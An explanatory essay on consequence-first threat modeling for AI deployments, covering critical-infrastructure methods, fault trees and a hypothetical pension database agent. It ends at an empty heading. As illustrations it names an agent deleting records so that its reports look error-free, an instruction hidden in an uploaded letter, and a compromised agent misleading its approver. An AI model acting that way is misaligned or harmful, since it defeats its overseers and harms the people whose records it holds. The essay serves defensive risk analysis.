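# Consequence-first threat modeling for frontier AI deployments

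## Two starting points for threat modeling: what a model can do and what must not happen

Consequence-first threat modeling is a way of working out how a system could cause serious harm. The analyst first specifies the outcomes that must not happen, called end states, and then works backward to find the pathways, or chains of events and conditions, that lead to them. Engineers have long used such methods on nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly start instead by measuring what a model can do, and add safeguards once its abilities cross a set level.

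"Consequence-first" describes a family of methods that start from an outcome that must not happen; it is not the name of a standard. One such method is the fault tree, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as a logic diagram that starts from one undesired "top event" and maps the combinations of failures that could produce it. Another is system-theoretic process analysis, which models a system as nested loops of control and feedback, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). The family also includes consequence-driven engineering for critical infrastructure, and safety frameworks from a few AI companies, including Meta, that open with catastrophic outcomes. The methods differ a good deal after this shared first step.

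### What a threat model is for

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, used to decide what to do about it. People reason this way in everyday life. *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), a teaching text on software security, gives the example of a traveler who lives 150 miles from Chicago's O'Hare airport and must decide when to leave for an evening flight, given the risk of traffic, a flat tire or bad weather. For software, the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. The answers inform how the team designs and tests the system and runs it after release.

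People disagree about what counts as a threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses a fairly narrow definition. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) defines threat modeling as anticipating how "threat actors" might use frontier AI to achieve harmful outcomes, and mapping the pathways to those outcomes. Read literally, this definition requires a hostile actor. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a wider view. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for federal information systems, counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as threat sources alongside attacks. It gives the example of a server going offline, which could result from a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

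The wider sense suits AI better because an AI system can do harm that nobody intended. The Forum's own list of risks goes beyond its definition by including AI systems that pursue objectives in conflict with human intentions.

### Where to begin

An analyst can start from assets, attackers, capabilities or consequences. Assets are the things worth protecting, which in Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* include users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions as well as data. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, argue for starting from assets partly because it saves work. A team that studies one attack at a time has to go through its product again for every new attack, but it can reuse a record of how each weakness affects the model, its data and its inputs.

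An analyst who starts from attackers asks who might want to do harm, what they are after and what means they have. One who starts from capabilities looks at what the model can do, such as writing working attack code, and projects forward to the harm that might result. One who starts from consequences picks a harmful event, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market (the Forum's example), and asks how AI could help bring it about. These starting points sometimes overlap. NIST treats assets and impacts as a single starting point, and Microsoft moves quickly from listing assets to asking what actions a system should never take.

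According to NIST, the starting point of a threat analysis can bias the results so that some risks go unnoticed, even though the choice should hardly matter in principle because every approach ends up considering the same factors in a different order. NIST adds that a second pass from another starting point can improve the analysis. The Frontier Model Forum likewise holds that effective threat modeling typically combines starting from catastrophic contexts with starting from capabilities. Neither organization ranks one starting point above the other.

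### One agent, two lists

Deployment means using a model for real tasks, where its outputs have effects outside a test. This includes a developer's internal use as well as public release. A company that lets an unreleased model edit the company's code or run its experiments has deployed that model.

In a hypothetical deployment, a pension administrator gives an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks through software tools) access to its member database for overnight maintenance. A manager asks whether the agent could permanently destroy the members' records.

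An analyst who starts from capabilities tests what the model can do, then works out what harm each ability could lead to. Suppose the model can write database commands, find flaws in software and work for hours unattended. It might exploit a flaw to gain access it should not have, then delete database records. It might also carry out a long plan of sabotage with nobody watching, or help an unskilled attacker do the same. Each threat on this list depends on an ability, so it looks less urgent if the model does badly on the test for that ability.

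An analyst who starts from the consequence writes down the end state, in which the records are gone and no copy can restore them. For this to happen, the live records must be lost and the backups must also fail.

The live records could be deleted in several ways. A resentful clerk who is entitled to use the agent could order it to delete them. This is misuse, in which a person with access to the AI system uses it to cause harm. The agent could also remove records that keep producing errors because its training rewarded error-free reports. This is misalignment, in which the system pursues something its developer and user did not intend. A stranger could hide an instruction in a letter uploaded to the member portal, and the agent could carry it out. This is compromise, in which an outsider takes over or corrupts the model, its inputs or the systems around it. Finally, the agent could confuse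 the live database with the test copy, perhaps because an engineer labeled it badly. This is a mistake, in which the AI system or a person causes harm without anyone intending it.

The agent's account may also be able to overwrite the backups, or the backups may have stopped running in March and nobody has tried to restore one since. Neither problem depends on how capable the model is, and a weak model can confuse two databases at least as easily as a strong one.

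The second list also has gaps. An agent that can query the database can send copies of the records to a stranger. The first analyst might well notice this while testing database commands, but the second would miss it unless their list included theft as a separate end state. A patient analyst could also reach the backups by starting from capabilities, so the example shows how the two lists can differ but not which approach finds more threats in practice.

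The four causes also overlap in borderline cases. Compromise covers more than hidden instructions. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe attackers who alter the training data or the model itself, and others who use an ordinary software flaw to reach the model's inputs. Microsoft's "accidental misuse", such as a user trusting a wrong answer, is a mistake under the definitions above, because the user meant no harm. The line between misalignment and mistake depends on what the system was pursuing. An agent that wipes the wrong database while trying to do the right job has made a mistake, whereas one that wipes records to improve its report is misaligned, even though the two deletions look the same to the pensioner and quite possibly in the logs.

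### Capability and risk

The capability in the pension case is the ability to issue a command that deletes a database. Safety engineers have terms for what lies between that capability and harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its definitions from international standards. A risk source is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. A hazard is a risk source with an inherent property, condition or state that can cause harm, such as high voltage. In the pension case, a vague rule about who approves deletions is a risk source, while the agent's standing permission to delete live records could reasonably be called a hazard. The harm is what happens to retired people whose payments stop.

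Usage in the AI literature is looser than this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats a model's capability as a common kind of hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the harder question of whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any system, or only in one that is also superintelligent and scheming, meaning that it deliberately works against its overseers.

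Risk is something else again. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explain it with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. In a rowboat the risk is great, and aboard the liner *Queen Elizabeth* it is small. Their formal version says that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The risk is then the whole set of answers,

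R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where each sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. A score on a capability test is none of these three. It is evidence about pᵢ, and only for the scenarios that need the ability in question. Move the same model from an isolated test machine to the pension database and its capabilities stay as they were, while the risk goes up.

This is why Ziosi and colleagues call the capability thresholds in company frameworks a proxy for risk. They contrast these thresholds with US aviation, which limits the probability of the bad outcome itself. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also find that many frontier companies' frameworks cover deployment context and affordances (roughly, the tools and access a model has) less systematically. Much of the case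 for working backward is based on that gap.

The proxy is useful because a developer can measure capabilities before anyone deploys the model. Nobody has the accident statistics needed to calculate a figure like aviation's for frontier AI, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the numbers that do exist often rest on expert opinion.

### The claim and the three meanings of coverage

Capability-based evaluation means testing what a model can do and choosing safeguards based on the results. The claim under test is that working backward from unacceptable end states covers the pathways to them better than capability-based evaluation does.

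The claim goes further than the advice from NIST and the Forum, which is to combine starting points. Even if a company that has always tested capabilities adds a backward analysis and finds new pathways, it may have found them because it looked a second time rather than because it worked backward. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same end states and about the same effort.

"Coverage" also needs a definition, because people use it for three different quantities. It can mean the share of real pathways that an analysis lists, the share that have a test or safeguard, or the share of total risk that the tests and safeguards address. The second is often smaller than the first, because listing a pathway doesn't block it. The third gives likely pathways more weight than remote ones.

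For this last sense there is a useful formula, though it measures the risk an analysis has identified, whether or not anyone has acted on it. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, define a completeness factor

C = P(known) / P(total),

the probability of failure from the causes in the analysis, divided by the probability of failure from any cause at all.

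Coverage can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by pathways listed, pathways safeguarded, or probability. Suppose an end state has ten real pathways. An analysis lists nine, and the company has safeguards for three of those. Coverage is 90 percent by listing and 30 percent by safeguards. If the unlisted pathway carries 80 percent of the probability, the nine listed pathways account for only 20 percent of the risk, and the three with safeguards account for at most that much.

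In real cases, nobody knows how many scenarios there are. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, an early and famous analysis of nuclear accidents. Critics worried that because the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, the study would miss scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agree, but add that each scenario on a list is a category, with "pipe break" covering breaks of every kind and size, so the count depends partly on how finely the analyst divides them. They propose adding a category called "other" and giving it its own probability. The one piece of evidence always available for estimating that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet.

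"Other" can be large. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) looked back at the Space Shuttle with a risk model that incorporated what NASA had learned from its two fatal accidents. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the actual risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted from the risks known then, so C in the formula was about 20 percent.

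They found something similar for nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study had predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, but the world's commercial reactors had three in about 15,000, or one in 5,000. Because two of the three came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, they estimated that the true risk at the time of the study was four to ten times the prediction. Three accidents are too few for a reliable ratio, but they suggest that the risk was underestimated, as it was for the Shuttle.

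These figures are a reason to expect less from the backward approach. Both concern probabilistic risk assessment, which starts from defined accidents such as loss of the crew. Everett and Dezfuli describe fault trees as one of its tools. Working backward did not make those analyses complete. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now classes completeness as a separate type of uncertainty, and addresses it partly by continuing to monitor and correct after the analysis is finished.

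Even the retrospective calculation can't be done for frontier AI. Everett and Dezfuli can base their estimate of a new rocket's total risk on history, since launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches. AI has no comparable record. Many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that these may favor incidents that drew public attention over those that were most probable or most severe. So nobody can say what percentage of the pathways, or of the risk, an analysis of an AI deployment has caught. But an analyst can run both approaches on the same deployment and see which serious pathways one found and the other missed.

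## Choosing the end states: the method from critical infrastructure

A backward analysis depends on the list of end states it starts from. In the pension example, the analyst listed only one, the permanent loss of the members' records, and so never looked at theft. Engineers who protect power grids and pipelines have a detailed procedure for making such a list and working back from it. Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research center, developed the procedure and named it Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE).

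The laboratory's researchers spent years closing security holes in energy systems before deciding that nobody could close them all. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) traces the method to a 2016 project with $300,000 in seed money. The method assumes that a skilled and determined hacker will get into any network they target. The owner therefore identifies the few functions that must not fail and changes the equipment so that a hacker already inside cannot make them fail. Steffenson, who manages this research at the laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that AI strengthens the case for this approach. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of severe flaws in operating systems and browsers, and Steffenson doubts that defenders can keep outmatching attackers on skill.

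Idaho National Laboratory and the company lead the work together, in four phases over 9 to 12 months. The company supplies 6 to 12 people, whose combined time equals one or two full-time jobs. According to the laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, cybersecurity and IT staff cannot do the work alone. A security analyst may know how to reach a pump's controller but not what happens to the pump when it runs dry.

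### Ranking the consequences

In the first phase, the team decides which events are bad enough to justify the rest of the work. It starts from the organization's critical functions, such as delivering power to a city. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) also has the team assume that the attacker already has access, including every password, and the knowledge and resources to carry out the attack. That way nobody can dismiss an event because a break-in seems unlikely.

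The team then writes an objective, which defines how much damage is too much, and a scope, which defines the systems it will examine. Together these form a "boundary condition". One example is an outage that is tied to the company's transmission lines, substations or connected systems and costs more than one million dollars to repair or recover from.

Next the team lists events that would meet the condition. It looks at human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters for ideas, then removes any event that nobody could cause by cyber means. The team sketches how an attacker might cause each remaining event and scores its severity. The example criteria come from electricity industry specialists, and each event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on each criterion.

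| Criterion | Weight | What earns 5 points | Turbine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area impacted | 3 | More than 1,500 MW of guaranteed demand unserved, or more than 3,000 MW of supply lost | 1 |
| Duration | 3 | Five days or more without full service, or a supply outage of over a month | 5 |
| Attack breadth | 3 | Many parts of the system hit, with no known recovery time | 3 |
| System integrity confidence | 2 | The owner can restore the system but cannot trust it | 3 |
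| Safety | 2 | A definite risk that may include loss of life | 1 |
| Cost | 1 | A liquidity crisis and possible bankruptcy | 3 |

The severity score is the weighted sum as a percentage of the highest possible sum:

severity = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ 5wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and sᵢ the points. The last column of the table scores an accident at a new power plant. A power interruption knocked out the control system, the oil pumps failed to start, and the steam turbine suffered $12 million in damage and cost the owner another $30 million in lost income. The weighted points come to 38 out of 70, or 54 percent. The example is a system failure with no attacker in it, so the scoring works equally well for accidents.

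A weighted sum can give a low rank to an outcome that must never happen. An event that kills several workers but scores only 1 on everything else gets 22 points out of 70, or 31 percent, and ranks well below the broken turbine. Freeman and colleagues suggest raising the weight on safety to 3 if that is the organization's main concern, but the event would still score only 36 percent against the turbine's 52. An AI developer who borrows this scale should probably add a rule that any event with the top score for safety goes on the list, whatever its total.

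The first phase produces a short list of "high-consequence events". Senior managers have to endorse the list before the team continues, partly because the team will soon need access to people and documents that business units may not want to share.

### From the consequence back to the attacker

In the second phase, the team describes the systems behind each event on the list. They draw a simple diagram, start with the component that would have to fail, and work backward through the equipment, software, suppliers and staff it depends on. They also record where each piece of information is and who can see it. Freeman and colleagues warn that an adversary could use the collected information as a roadmap, and tell the team to plan how to protect it before gathering any.

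In the third phase, the team uses the description to plan the attack. Each scenario describes how the attacker reaches a target, what they do there, and when and how they trigger the attack. It also lists the attacker's "critical needs", which are the documents, equipment or software they must obtain first. Defenders can watch for attempts to obtain them.

Freeman and colleagues compare the routes to the branches of a tree and tell the team to look for the trunk, where the branches meet, instead of trying to list every route. They acknowledge that the scenarios are not all-inclusive and advise against getting caught up in countless possibilities. CCE's coverage could therefore be low when measured by routes listed but high when measured by routes safeguarded, because one barrier at the trunk also blocks routes that nobody wrote down. This works only if every route passes through the trunk,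 which a handful of plausible scenarios cannot establish.

In the fourth phase, the team turns the scenarios into proposals for management. It brings in experts who have not worked on the project, since they may be more objective, and looks first for "protections", changes that make the event impossible to cause by cyber means. For example, if the event is overfilling a storage tank, the team can fit a float switch that physically cuts power to the pump when the liquid gets too high, so that an attacker who controls the pump's software still cannot overfill the tank. Where no such change is practical, the team proposes "mitigations", which help the company detect an attack, respond to it or recover from it. Executives then decide which proposals to fund.

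### The Baltavia substation outage

Idaho National Laboratory's published teaching case, *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), is a fictional account loosely based on two attacks in Ukraine. In December 2015, attackers hit three power distribution companies with about 53 substations between them, and crews restored power by hand in less than four hours. A year later, an attack on a single transmission substation cut power for an hour and a quarter.

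Baltavia is an imaginary country that wants to sell electricity to western Europe, and foreign adversaries want to spoil its reputation as a supplier. The western part of its grid has five substations in a ring, three of which connect to the European market. The utility has just installed networked battery systems in those three to power the substations' control equipment. To cut costs, it employs few line workers, and a crew takes three hours or more on average to reach a site.

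The team's boundary condition is a disruption at one of the three critical substations that reduces Baltavia's full delivery capability to Europe for six hours or more. The team marks area, cost and safety as not applicable and scores four events on the remaining criteria.

| Event | Breadth (weight 1) | Duration (weight 3) | Confidence (weight 2) | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker disconnects the substation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
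| 2. Attacker disconnects it and disables the control center's systems | 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| 3. Attacker cuts the substation's communications | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 4. Attacker runs down its batteries, then disconnects it | 3 | 5 | 5 | 28 |

Event 4 scores highest and is the only one to go forward. It is also the only one that lasts six hours, so the other three never met the boundary condition. The scoring here mostly confirms a decision the team made when it set the boundary at six hours.

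In the second phase, the team catalogs the wiring diagrams, manuals, software, procedures and staff contacts relevant to the event. It notes that the batteries can take up to 24 hours to recover from a low charge. In the third phase, it develops a scenario in which the attacker gets in through an on-call engineer's remote connection, drains the batteries and suppresses the alarms. Twelve hours later, the attacker disconnects the substation from the grid. The control equipment then has neither outside power nor battery power, so the utility cannot reconnect the substation remotely.

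The main protection is to take the battery system off the network and carry its readings over dedicated wiring. Operators would also check a separate meter at fixed times. Another change would move one of the substation's two outside power feeds beyond the switches that the substation's own controller can open. The team adds a long list of access controls, logging and recovery drills that would make an attack harder but not impossible.

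The case shows how the phases fit together, but its writers invented both the problem and the solution, so it is not evidence that CCE finds more than other methods would. The real engagements are a little more informative. Oberhaus describes work with a natural gas company, where the team started with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets. The laboratory and its partners have completed more than 35 training and security engagements. However, this is the laboratory's own account, and it does not compare CCE with another method used on the same system by a different team.

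### Adding the causes that CCE leaves out

CCE assumes a deliberate attacker, so the team keeps only events that a hostile person could cause by cyber means. For an AI deployment, the team has to apply a wider test and keep any event that the AI system could contribute to through misuse, misalignment, compromise or mistake.

Some of the method needs little change for AI agents. It assumes that the attacker already has access, which fits an AI agent well because the company gives the agent passwords and documentation to do its job. A misaligned agent with broad permissions looks much like the insider that the CCE team imagines.

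The method fits mistakes less well than attacks. In the third phase, the team looks for the route that an attacker would find easiest, or one that exposes a blind spot. An agent that confuses two databases isn't looking for a route, and is most likely to go wrong where it works most often or where its instructions are vaguest. The search for critical needs doesn't help much either, because an agent may already have the wiring diagrams that an outside saboteur would have to obtain, and a confused agent can do damage without them.

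The protections carry over best to AI deployments. A float switch stops a tank from overfilling whether the command to fill it came from a saboteur, a misaligned agent or a tired operator. A pension administrator could get similar protection from a backup that no account used by the agent can alter.

A developer might also replace the model before a 9-to-12-month engagement ends. The third phase would then need revisiting, since the new model may be able to do things the old one could not. But the list of end states and the description of the backups would still hold, which is a practical advantage of starting from consequences.

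### Writing an end state for an AI deployment

"The agent causes serious data loss" is a poor end state. The pension administrator could instead write, "The records of more than 1,000 members cannot be restored from any copy within five working days, and those members miss a monthly payment."

The second version has a number, a time limit and a named set of records, so two people would probably agree on whether a given incident qualifies. The figures need reasons, as they have in Baltavia. Officials there might smooth over a two-hour outage, but a six-hour outage would damage confidence in the country's power supply. The administrator might choose five days because payroll closes five days before payments go out.

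It is also observable, because someone can try to restore the records and check whether the payments went out. By contrast, "the agent turns against the administrator" describes a motive, which may never show up in the logs. The better version doesn't mention the agent, so it covers every cause, including a backup that failed months earlier.

Finally, it names the people who bear the loss. CCE is weaker on this point. Freeman and colleagues combine the attacker's view of worthwhile damage with the company's view of what it can withstand. Their cost criterion includes repairs and replacement power but not legal or other reparations, so it omits much of the harm an outage does to everyone else. A pension administrator could survive a week's delay that leaves a retired member unable to pay the rent. Someone who represents the members, such as a trustee, should therefore help set the threshold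 for this end state (a "loss" in system-theoretic analysis).

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Lawmakers have already defined some end states for frontier developers. In AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law that California enacted in September 2025, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

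- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical. It has the same casualty and property thresholds, the same single-incident requirement and the same three kinds of model behavior. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate lists the law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

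The first half of this definition is a good end state, with checkable numbers. The second half restricts which pathways count. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to calculate doses, a pharmacist supervises it, and an error kills 60 patients. Nobody built a weapon, the system stayed under control, and an honest error is neither a cyberattack nor murder. On a plain reading, the deaths fall outside the definition even though they exceed its threshold. The two laws cover many forms of misuse, misalignment and compromise but largely leave out mistakes.

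The lawmakers began with a consequence, but both laws also direct large developers to set thresholds for identifying models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, addresses "systemic risk". The Code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains. The Act's definition, which the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL reproduces, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These risks must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no casualty figure and does not require the harm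 to come from a single incident.

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and describe and justify their own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable.

The EU definition therefore covers far more kinds of harm than the American ones, but an analyst cannot work backward from "society as a whole" until someone turns it into an event. The EU's incident-reporting rules describe harm more concretely. According to the law firm BCLP, a developer has two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an event that an engineer could put at the top of a diagram.

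The loss of 1,000 pension records would fall far below the American thresholds. A company that deploys a model needs its own end states in addition to the legal ones.

### Harm that builds up slowly

If swindlers used AI to take $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the victims would lose $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but the thefts would be hard to call a single incident. The single-incident requirement makes the definition easier to apply, but it excludes harm spread across many small incidents.

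The pension agent could do something similar. Suppose it misreads a rule and underpays 40,000 members by $6 a month. No records disappear, and few members are likely to complain about $6. The administrator can still write an end state based on the total loss: "Underpayments to members total more than $500,000 in any 12 months." At $240,000 a month, the underpayments would exceed that limit in the third month. Somebody has to keep the running total, which would also help to catch the error.

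Other slow changes matter because they make a sudden event worse. The Ukrainian crews restored power quickly because they could operate the system by hand. Baltavia's utility had cut back on such workers to save money, so a similar attack could do more damage there. If pension staff forget how to run payments without the agent, no member loses anything that month, but the next outage will last longer. An analyst who starts from the outage and asks why it would last so long has a good chance of finding this loss of skill.

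Backward analysis is hardest when the harm is itself a slow change. For example, persuasive models might gradually shift what a population believes about its politicians. Harmful manipulation is on the EU's list, but people will disagree about how much influence is too much, and there may be no particular day when the damage clearly occurs. An analyst could set a limit on an indicator, such as a survey result, but the limit would be somewhat arbitrary. The analysis would also trace pathways to the indicator rather than to the harm, and the indicator might move for reasons unrelated to AI.

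### Outcomes nobody listed

Baltavia's boundary condition concerns exports, so it excludes an outage at either of the two substations with no link to the European market, no matter how many Baltavian homes lose power. The later phases cannot correct this omission because the team collects information only about the event it has chosen.

Ranking can have the same effect on events the team did list. Event 2 scored 22 out of 30 and was not analyzed further. Taking the batteries off the network would not stop an attacker from disabling the control center, although some of the general security measures might.

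Official lists of AI risks raise a similar worry. The AI company Hugging Face warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft of the EU Code, that concentrating on a few categories would leave risks with better recent evidence short of resources. The final Code has an open-ended list, which helps only if developers add to it. Any filter at this stage, including Meta's criteria for which catastrophic outcomes its framework covers, removes some outcomes before anyone has traced how they might happen.

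The easiest remedy is to invite more people at the start. CCE brings in new experts in the fourth phase, after the end states are settled. The laboratory's examples of past team members range from system engineers to procurement staff but include no customers. A pension administrator could ask a few members, and the people who handle their complaints, what they most fear losing.

Capability tests can also add end states to the list, as they might add theft in the pension example. Freeman and colleagues describe CCE as iterative, so a team can revise its list, but the later phases include no step for finding end states that the team missed in the first phase.

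## Working backward with logic trees

A CCE team that has chosen its high-consequence event sketches a few plausible attacks and looks for a point they all pass through. Fault trees are a stricter way to work back from an end state. The analyst writes the end state at the top as the "top event", asks what would directly cause it, and then asks the same question of each answer. The analyst stops at events that need no further explanation or that nobody knows more about. The finished diagram shows which events are enough on their own and which have to happen together. If the analyst can assign probabilities to the events at the bottom, they can calculate the probability of the top event.

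### From missiles to reactors

The method came from the aerospace industry. Engineers on the Minuteman missile program drew only three fault trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a "fault launch". Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues report in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that analyzing these three events led the engineers to examine an entire complex system. A short list of end states can therefore still lead to a wide search.

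In 1953, General Electric, which ran the Hanford plutonium reactors for the US government, tried to calculate the probability of a disaster by following chains of small malfunctions and mistakes. Eight months later, it concluded that it could not get realistic figures. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), one reason was that its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure.

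Full-scale probabilistic risk assessment began with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, though fault trees are older. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor who led the study, proposed combining the trees with more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disavowed its executive summary. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) credits the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island with rescuing the work. That accident involved a small loss of coolant, and Bartel notes that the study had ranked such leaks as much more important than people had thought.

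### A fault tree for one hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its patient database. The hospital and its figures are fictional. The agent can delete records, a staff member must approve each deletion, and the hospital keeps backups. The end state is the loss of patient records that cannot be restored from any copy.

Gates join the events in the tree. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below the gate happens, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one does.

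- Patient records are lost for good (AND)
  - The backups fail to restore them
  - The live records disappear (AND)
    - The approver lets a harmful deletion through
    - The agent requests a harmful deletion (OR)
      - because of misalignment
      - because of misuse
      - because of compromise

The analyst should move down the tree in small steps. NASA's later manual, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), calls this the "Think Small" rule. An analyst who jumps from "the backups fail to restore them" to "there is no backup" will miss the case where a good backup exists but nobody has the key to decrypt it.

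Another rule forbids miracles. If a part would pass the fault on by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally. For example, suppose a nightly job copies the live database over the backup. The job might crash on the night of the deletion and save the records, but the analyst may not count on that.

A cut set is a combination of events that together suffice for the end state, and a minimal cut set has no event to spare. The hospital loses its records if

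(misalignment OR misuse OR compromise) AND approval fails AND backups fail.

Multiplying out the bracket, as in ordinary algebra, gives three minimal cut sets. Each contains one cause, a failed approval and a failed backup.

This list is useful even without numbers. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a cut set with only one event is often a weak link, since that event can cause the end state by itself. The hospital's tree has no single-event cut sets. Approval and backups appear in all three cut sets, so they are what CCE calls the trunk of the tree.

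### Putting numbers on the tree

If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the probability that at least one of three such events happens is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), where a, b and c are their individual probabilities. This is close to a + b + c when all three are small.

Suppose that the yearly chance of a harmful deletion request is 0.01 from misalignment, 0.02 from misuse and 0.05 from compromise. The approver fails to stop such a request 0.1 of the time, and the backups fail 0.05 of the time. Then

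P(loss) ≈ (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05) × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0004 a year,

or about once in 2,500 years. The exact formula for the OR gate gives 0.00039, so the shortcut costs little.

The next step is to assess how much each event matters. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe three measures: the share of the top event's probability that involves the event, how far that probability falls if the event never happens, and how far it rises if the event is certain to happen.

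| Event | Invented probability | Share of the risk involving it | Yearly risk if it never happens | Yearly risk if it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.01 a year | 12.5% | 0.00035 | 0.005 |
| Misuse | 0.02 a year | 25% | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| Compromise | 0.05 a year | 62.5% | 0.00015 | 0.005 |
| Approval fails | 0.1 per request | 100% | 0 | 0.004 |
| Backups fail | 0.05 per deletion | 100% | 0 | 0.008 |

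Eliminating compromise, which no security team could promise, would cut the risk by about 62 percent. Making the backups ten times more reliable would cut it by 90 percent, to 0.00004, whatever the cause of the deletion. The percentage would be the same even if the estimates for the causes were wrong. If misalignment were five times as likely as assumed, the total risk would be 0.0006, and better backups would reduce it to 0.00006. But the hospital depends heavily on those backups, and if they failed every time, the risk would be twenty times the original.

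A real hospital would have to estimate such figures from expert judgment or simulation, so the answer would be much less certain than 0.0004 looks.

### When one failure makes another more likely

The calculation assumed that the approver catches a compromised agent as often as any other. But an attacker who controls the agent can also control what it tells the approver, and might describe the deletion as a routine removal of duplicates. Suppose approval then fails half the time on that branch. The compromise cut set rises from 0.00025 to

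0.05 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00125.

With the other two cut sets unchanged, the total is 0.0014 a year, three and a half times the first answer. Compromise now accounts for 89 percent of it.

Two events are dependent when one changes the probability of the other. The general rule for an AND gate is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and multiplying P(A) × P(B) is correct only when A doesn't affect the probability of B. In the hospital, the approver's overall record could look good because most requests come from an uncompromised agent.

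The error gets worse if the attacker can reach the backups too. If the backups also fail half the time on the compromise branch, the total is about 0.0127, roughly 32 times the first answer. Making the backups ten times more reliable against ordinary faults would then reduce the risk by only about 1 percent. So the earlier conclusion about backups holds only if neither the agent nor anyone who takes it over can tamper with them.

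Nuclear regulators faced this problem in the 1960s. According to Bartel, the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. The estimates ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year. At the low end, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Commission blamed the large error on the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents, in which several parts fail for the same reason. Bartel's example is a pair of pumps that both fail because of the same incorrect maintenance. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention check valves that were installed backwards, which went unnoticed because nobody tested them afterward.

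The hospital could create a common cause of failure by replacing its human approver with a second copy of the agent's model. The tree would still show two separate events, but an instruction that fooled one copy would probably fool the other. For this reason, Stamatelatos and colleagues treat identical components in one cut set as a warning sign.

### Event trees and attack trees

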